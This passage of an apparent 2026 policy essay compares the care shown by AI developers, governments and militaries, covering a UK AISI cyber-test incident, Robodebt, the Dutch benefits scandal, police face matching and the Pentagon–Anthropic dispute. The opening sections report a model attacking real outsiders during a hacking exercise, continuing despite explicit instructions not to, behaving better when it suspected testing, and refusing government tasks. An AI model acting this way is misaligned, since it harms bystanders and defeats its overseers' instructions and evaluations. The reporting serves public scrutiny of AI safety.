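AISI bears some of the blame, because it chose the conditions and, by the definition used here, was the one deploying the model. It knew that internet access was on, whereas Anthropic, in its own tests, did not. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for the test. Some of its instructions were also faulty, and led the model to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the exercise without going out of bounds. The danger was already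 known, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in four days before the unsanctioned activity began on July 25.

In AISI's defence, the public benefits from knowing what these models can do, and a test that is too cautious won't reveal it. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a self-critical report a week later. It has since argued that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves (AISI, 2026), which was equally true in July.

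Anthropic is partly to blame because its model, Mythos 5, also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Anthropic had identified Mythos 5's PyPI attack on Friday, July 24, and the trouble in AISI's test began the next day. If Anthropic did not warn AISI that weekend, it deserves considerably more of the blame.

Both organisations published longer studies on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They gave the model up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 went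 ahead with the attack every time, although it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

They then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery |
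|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newest models do far better than Mythos 5, but the two organisations interpret this differently, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer models suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

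The table also shows how little Anthropic had learned from its own tests. At release, Anthropic described the behaviour of Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 attempted the attack more than seven times as often. The company has since conceded that its pre-release checks gave no warning of problems this severe, so it can hardly have consciously disregarded the risk. But since September every developer has known that such tests can miss a great deal, and a company that relies on them alone from now on will have a weaker excuse.

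### Holding a model back

Companies have also shown restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered capable enough at hacking to be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave access to a limited group of companies in critical industries so that they could prepare their defences first. AISI also tested the model and found that it was not much better than its rivals at single hacking tasks, but that it could chain them together into long attacks.

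If the danger was real, Learned Hand's test would recommend Anthropic's decision to wait. Waiting hurt Anthropic and its would-be customers, while most of the benefit went to strangers whose software had security flaws. A firm that counted only its own share of the harm might well have sold the model. But the decision also brought Anthropic a lot of attention and favour with large customers, so it doesn't prove that the company was acting against its interests.

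A small group in a private online forum also gained access to the restricted model on the day of the announcement and kept using it, though reportedly not for hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic moved faster with internal use than with public release. It reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting it work more widely as an agent on internal tasks, which is a very short time for a model that can work on its own for many hours. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, during monitored use, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes. Three days after publishing its risk report on the model, Anthropic (2026) also had to clarify that it had attacked only one key component of its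 monitoring system to look for weaknesses, not the whole system.

Anthropic kept to the same approach with Mythos 5. The model is available by invitation only and lacks the safety filters built into Fable 5, the version anyone can buy, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Vetting customers instead of filtering what they do makes sense for defenders who need the model's full abilities, but it doesn't prevent the model from attacking outsiders on its own initiative.

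Then in September, a month after AISI had reported the worst behaviour it had seen from any model, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute to test. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI's later figure for the model, 0.3%, was reassuring, but Anthropic did not have that figure when it decided to release the model. In Anthropic's own re-creation of such exercises, Mythos 5.1 had taken severely harmful action about 30% of the time, down from about 80% for Mythos 5.

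OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. AISI found that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). For these tests, AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so whether the release was justified depends mainly on how well those filters work.

### Grading the developers

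Individual cases are weak evidence of which developers are the most careful overall. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, tries to compare them in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. On a scale where an A is worth about 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.67 (C+), OpenAI 2.31 (C+) and Google DeepMind 2.08 (C). The other five, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

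The institute campaigns against the race to build such systems, so it was unlikely to grade generously. The order is more informative than the grades, and it fits the cases in one respect, because xAI, the company behind Grok's images, ranks well below the top three. But the index mostly measures what companies write down and disclose, and it was not designed to detect badly behaved models. The developer with the highest score later built the model with the worst record in AISI's simulations. The index also rewards openness, which a count of incidents penalises, so a developer that does badly on both, as xAI does, is probably careless.

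### Does wide use find faults early?

The companies' best defence is that most releases have done little harm, and that only real use shows what is wrong with a model. This defence has some merit. ChatGPT's users spotted a fault within days that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only once Anthropic's staff were using it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it, as OpenAI did in that case within three days.

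But a company can find a fault without exposing everyone to it. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in a million each day, and the company takes three days to notice. If the company releases it to 500 million people at once, the update harms 1,500 of them in that time. If the company starts with 5 million people, the update harms 15, which is probably enough for someone to notice. So the argument supports releasing a model in stages, as long as the company measures the right thing at each stage. OpenAI did try its update on a small group first, but it measured whether people liked the update, and they liked the flattery.

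Using an AI system also reveals only the faults that someone can see. Nobody outside Anthropic noticed the break-ins at the two organisations it reached, and Anthropic itself did not find the January break-in until August. Similarly, a woman may never learn that a stranger has used Grok to undress her in a photo.

Some harms can't be undone by withdrawing the product. Retiring an OpenAI model doesn't bring back anyone who has died, and people who have saved an image can go on sharing it after xAI has blocked the tool that made it. A company can change a stolen password but can't get back stolen data. In these cases early discovery protects only later victims, so companies have to take precautions before release.

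The good record so far is also weaker evidence about disasters than it seems. Suppose companies have made 1,000 releases without a catastrophe. If the chance of one were 3 in 1,000 per release, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the record can't rule out a risk that large with much confidence. If a catastrophe cost $100 billion, that risk would mean an expected loss of $300 million per release. This calculation also assumes that the next model is only as dangerous as the last thousand, but it will probably be better at hacking than any of them.

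## How careful have governments been with AI in welfare, policing and surveillance?

Court cases and public inquiries have revealed more about what officials knew in a few government failures than the public knows about most decisions by AI companies. Two of the best-documented failures happened in Australian and Dutch benefits offices before ChatGPT existed.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported with tax records going back to 2010. Entitlement depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the scheme assumed they had earned their annual income evenly across the year. An expert witness explained in The Conversation that this assumption makes little sense for people without steady full-time work, particularly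 students.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then stops working and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. (These figures are invented.) The student earned nothing while on benefits and was entitled to every payment. But the scheme averages the year's income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be only A$75. It calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,525 that the student does not owe. The student has to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

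Robodebt used a simple rule rather than machine learning, but automation let the department apply it to hundreds of thousands of people with little human checking. According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices later gave evidence, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts.

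Officials had plenty of warning. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the later inquiry. A tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal, so each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the scheme continued. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court held that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

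A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in a preface that it was "remarkable how little interest" there had been in whether the scheme was legal (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

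This is a clearer case of recklessness than almost anything in the companies' record. The department could have checked people's actual earnings before demanding money. That would have taken staff time, but the only revenue lost would have been money that people did not owe. The case matters for AI because a department that didn't check a division calculation for four years is unlikely to examine a machine-learning model closely, and the model's errors would be much harder to spot.

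### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare. According to NL Times (2020), from 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share, and it regarded dual nationality as suspicious. It stopped their benefits without giving reasons and reclaimed what it had already paid. Reuters (2021) reported that around 10,000 families had been forced to repay tens of thousands of euros each. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number of wrongly accused parents higher, in the tens of thousands, and adds that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

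Unlike Robodebt, this scandal involved machine learning. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes a model that scored applications for the risk of error and learned from past cases. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official checked the applications with the highest risk scores without knowing why they had scored so high.

A fairer model would have spread suspicion more evenly, but families that had made small mistakes would still have faced ruinous repayments because of how officials read the law. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. Officials had known of the problem for years. In 2017 the national ombudsman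 criticised the tax office's treatment of several hundred families, and one of the tax office's own lawyers advised it to compensate them. The tax office continued despite these warnings, which was reckless regardless of any faults in the software.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Judge McMahon's ruling in the resulting lawsuits, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how officials chose which grants to cancel. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) led the review. Neither had worked in government or assessed a grant before.

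The endowment's staff had already rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox took the grants rated as having no connection and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT. He and Cavanaugh never read the applications. Fox asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all" to DEI and told it to answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs.

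Some grantees had taken leave from their jobs to do the work, so the harm was easy to foresee. Reading the applications would have taken little effort by comparison. But better prompts might not have saved many grants. The endowment's acting chairman testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate", and officials largely used ChatGPT to supply reasons for cuts they already wanted to make. Cavanaugh was asked under oath whether he regretted that people had lost income, and he said no, because reducing the deficit mattered more, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

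McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations breached the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She also criticised the use of ChatGPT, but most of her legal objections would still apply if Fox had sorted the grants by hand.

### Arrests based on a face match

Police facial recognition compares a picture of a suspect with a large collection of photos and returns the closest faces. If the collection holds 10 million people and the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million (these figures are also invented), a search will match about 10 innocent people, plus the culprit if they are in the collection. Without other evidence, each of the 11 has at best a 9% chance of being the right person. A match is therefore a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them.

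Some American police seem to have arrested people on the basis of a face recognition match without investigating further. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, allegedly relied solely on such a match to identify him as a cheque fraudster. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported. The judge said that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and denied the detective immunity at this stage.

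A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail is suing over a false facial recognition match by police in North Dakota (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). US marshals had arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). In Florida, police arrested Richard Dillon even though he told them he had been more than 300 miles away from the crime. He was later cleared.

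These are mostly allegations, and no court has yet decided who was at fault. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen such arrests in recent years. That is few compared with the number of searches police run, although some victims may never learn that software picked them out. The cases are better evidence about particular officers than about police in general. Osorio alleges in his complaint that his local department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads. If so, the detective had been told about the precaution, which makes it harder to call the arrest mere negligence.

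### Federal rules and their waivers

The United States has rules for federal agencies' use of AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Vought (2025) calls a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, the agency must test it, assess its likely effects, and have a reviewer who did not help develop it look for gaps. The agency must then monitor the results and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using these systems.

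An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to the budget office and normally publish a summary. Small pilots, intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt. The rules give the public no rights enforceable in court. They also don't cover software that follows only human-written rules, so they probably wouldn't apply to an American version of Robodebt.

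Several agencies missed the deadline, as FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has more than 50 high-impact uses, did not publish its updated list until July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the list showed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used an AI translation tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public inventory recorded it as deployed. ICE also deleted the entries on a licence-plate reader's safeguards and relabelled the reader as a pilot, though it had been in operation since September 2025. ICE did retire its "Hurricane Score", which had rated immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond.

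In September DHS adopted a directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. Waivers must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but a critic quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) points out that they need no independent review and never expire. The same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and flag possible crimes before they happen. ICE says it will check any AI used under the contract against the directive, but this is little reassurance if one official can waive the relevant parts.

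Immigration agents in Minnesota have used AI on the street, scanning people's faces with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, and searching government databases for a match, according to the opinion piece *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026). The city of Minneapolis estimates that the agents' operation led to 4,000 arrests, but that figure doesn't show how many depended on the app or how often the app was wrong.

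McMahon could quote Fox's prompt only because it had survived, and officials have some freedom to discard such evidence. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Material that an agency relies on for a decision may count as one, but agencies can destroy "transitory" AI records when they no longer need them.

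### Repression is not recklessness

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out people for investigation. It combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it flagged lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to a leaked Chinese government bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

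The mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang was deliberate policy, although China said the camps were vocational centres set up to prevent terrorism. In the Model Penal Code's terms, officials acted purposely. Xinjiang is therefore evidence that some governments will use AI to do harm on purpose, which can be worse, rather than evidence that governments are careless with it.

Carelessness and deliberate repression need different remedies. Testing, human review and appeals help when officials want to avoid harming the wrong person. They do much less against officials who want to persecute a whole group, and a more accurate system would help those officials find the group's members. Preventing repression requires limits on what the state may collect and do, enforced by courts that the government can't overrule. Both problems matter even in a democracy, because a government with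 decent aims may carelessly build a surveillance system and then hand it to a successor with worse aims. DHS's ban on improper mass surveillance guards against this, so the power to waive it is more worrying than a late inventory.

### The part played by suppliers

Private firms had only a supporting role in Robodebt. The department devised the averaging rule, while private debt collectors pursued some of the people it accused. The consultancy PwC also received nearly A$1 million to review the scheme but never delivered its final report.

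American immigration enforcement relies much more on suppliers. Palantir provides ICE's case management and analytics (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). A Thomson Reuters subsidiary won the $125 million monitoring contract. These firms answer to the agency that pays them, not to the people whose records they process, so they have little commercial reason to ask whether officers check the results. Suppliers can still refuse work, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

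OpenAI's role in the grant cancellations was smaller, and nothing in McMahon's account suggests that the company knew what Fox was doing. But general-purpose chatbots do remove one safeguard. An agency that buys a specialised system has to state its purpose in writing, which gives someone a chance to object. An official with a chatbot can start sorting grants immediately, without that step.

### How well did democracy correct the mistakes?

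Defenders of the state can say that inquiries, courts and elections exposed these programmes and ended several of them. Australia's Robodebt commission held 303 hours of hearings, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. No AI company has faced a comparable inquiry. The inquiry was an election promise, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so voters could choose a government that would investigate. In the Netherlands, the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021.

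But governments were slow to correct their mistakes. Robodebt ran for almost three years after it became notorious, whereas OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of ChatGPT within three days. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI lost very little by going back to the previous version. Still, people who depend on a benefit can't switch providers, as ChatGPT's users could have. Australia's governing coalition won two elections while Robodebt was running. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned with his cabinet, won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024.

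Courts were not reliably faster. McMahon's ruling came 13 months after the grant cancellations. One plaintiff, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had been awarded $60,000 to spend the year ending April 30, 2026 writing a book. She won her case a week after that year ended. Sovereign immunity can also make it harder to win damages from a government.

Taxpayers paid for most of the redress. In June 2026 an Australian court approved A$475 million in further compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had wrongly collected. The Dutch government promised each family at least €30,000. Three years later, many were still waiting for effective compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare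 benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

The officials responsible faced much lighter consequences. Australia's public service commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct, but it had no power to punish those who had left. A staff member at Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system, alleges that it threatened her over her part in the inquiry (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). If she is right, people may be less willing to talk to the next inquiry.

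## Are armed forces more careless with AI than the firms that supply them?

Armed forces can classify their mistakes, so the public seldom learns as much about them as Australians learned about Robodebt. In 2026, however, a court case between the Pentagon and Anthropic revealed some of what each side knew and wanted.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human approving each attack. At first the Pentagon did not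 treat these limits as a danger, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

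Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 2, Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, signed the memo describing Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. Anthropic received formal notices under two laws on March 4. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

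### The case for each side

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Amodei said he based this on his knowledge of how the models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. Five months later, Claude models in the company's own tests broke into real companies' systems and explained away evidence that their targets were real, which supported his view. A weapon that made the same mistake could kill people before anyone noticed.

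On surveillance, Anthropic objected that the law is out of date. An agency can lawfully obtain many scattered facts about a person, but it used to need a lot of staff to piece them together. AI can do that for millions of people at once, so "any lawful use" could permit surveillance that nobody foresaw when the laws were written. Amodei had also warned in an essay that such tools could help a government become totalitarian.

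The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to fight, within the law. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeal. It argues that a company can decline the military's business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection is serious because the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and a commander can't wait that long for a replacement. Amodei, however, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

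The government also feared that Anthropic's limits could make an operation fail. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, the proposal was unworkable, because nobody would have time to call during a missile attack. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify this as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

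Lin found it undisputed that once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two prohibitions were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or find out if the military broke them. But Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, and training can lead a model to refuse a task.

Government lawyers said that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That argument undermines the Pentagon's position, because experts who can't examine a model well enough to rule out sabotage will struggle to show that it can safely pick targets. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so opacity can't explain why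 it singled out Anthropic.

The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, accepting the two limits would have restricted it little that year, though a government may reasonably object to a supplier's contract binding its future choices. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted the freedom to do these things, which is weaker evidence of recklessness than doing them would be.

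### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because Congress requires disputes under the newer law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Final catch-all verb | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
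| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25, by 2 to 1 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Hegseth and Trump then attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology when they announced the ban. In his four-page memo, Michael also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

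She also found that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The law allows an exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the government's file did not show which alternatives officials had considered. The memo had warned of "backdoors" without explaining how they would work, and the government later retreated from that claim. These are signs of careless decision-making, though about a supplier rather than a weapon. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from someone else.

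The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the government.

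Katsas held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does both, whatever its intentions. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might be unable to turn Claude off remotely, but the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would shape each of them. He called it "deeply sobering" that over-restricted models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

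The majority also relied on past refusals. The Next Web's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Claude had more than once declined tasks that government users wanted done. Lin had given little weight to one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal during a battle would matter far more than one at a health agency, but the Pentagon can check for refusals when it tests each model before using it.

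On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's reading of much the same events. The two courts disagree less about the statutes than the headlines suggest, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of the older, narrower law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The verbs before "manipulate" in the 2018 law include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that Congress meant hostile acts of deception. Anthropic had openly stated its terms and refused to change them. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the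 majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. Their reading seems better, because under the majority's definitions a supplier that enforces almost any licence restriction is manipulating its product to deny the government something.

Neither court decided whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons. Katsas left it to the president and the defense secretary to weigh such risks, so in practice the people who want to use a system also judge whether it is ready.

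On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta is among those supporting the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

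### What American policy allows

An "any lawful use" clause protects only as far as the law does. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding where and when to activate a weapon without approving each target.

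The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision, don't need that review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The Council of Europe's AI treaty would not provide a binding rule in its place, since it does not cover national defense.

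The Pentagon has also neglected the council and staff who are supposed to make its AI responsible. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that the department's Responsible AI Working Council had held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. Bot Mutiny noted that the Pentagon had people in only three of its 10 authorised responsible-AI jobs in February 2026. Filling the other seven would add very little to the hundreds of billions of dollars the department spends each year. The vacancies suggest that checking AI is a low priority, though they don't prove that any particular weapon is unsafe.

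Development, by contrast, is a high priority. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, along with a study led by Elon Musk, the former politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. Musk's and Luckey's companies sell AI or autonomous systems to the Pentagon, so both have a financial reason to favour building more.

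### The terms rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment. It said it shared both of Anthropic's limits, and added a third against using AI for high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published allowed use for "all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause may forbid very little, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each target.

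OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. It would run its models only in the cloud, not on weapons, keep control of its safety filters and have staff with security clearances oversee their use. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to employees, but it could restrain the military more than Anthropic's contract did, because Anthropic could not see or block what users did. By the D.C. Circuit's definitions, OpenAI also has more power than Anthropic to "manipulate" how its product works. After criticism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

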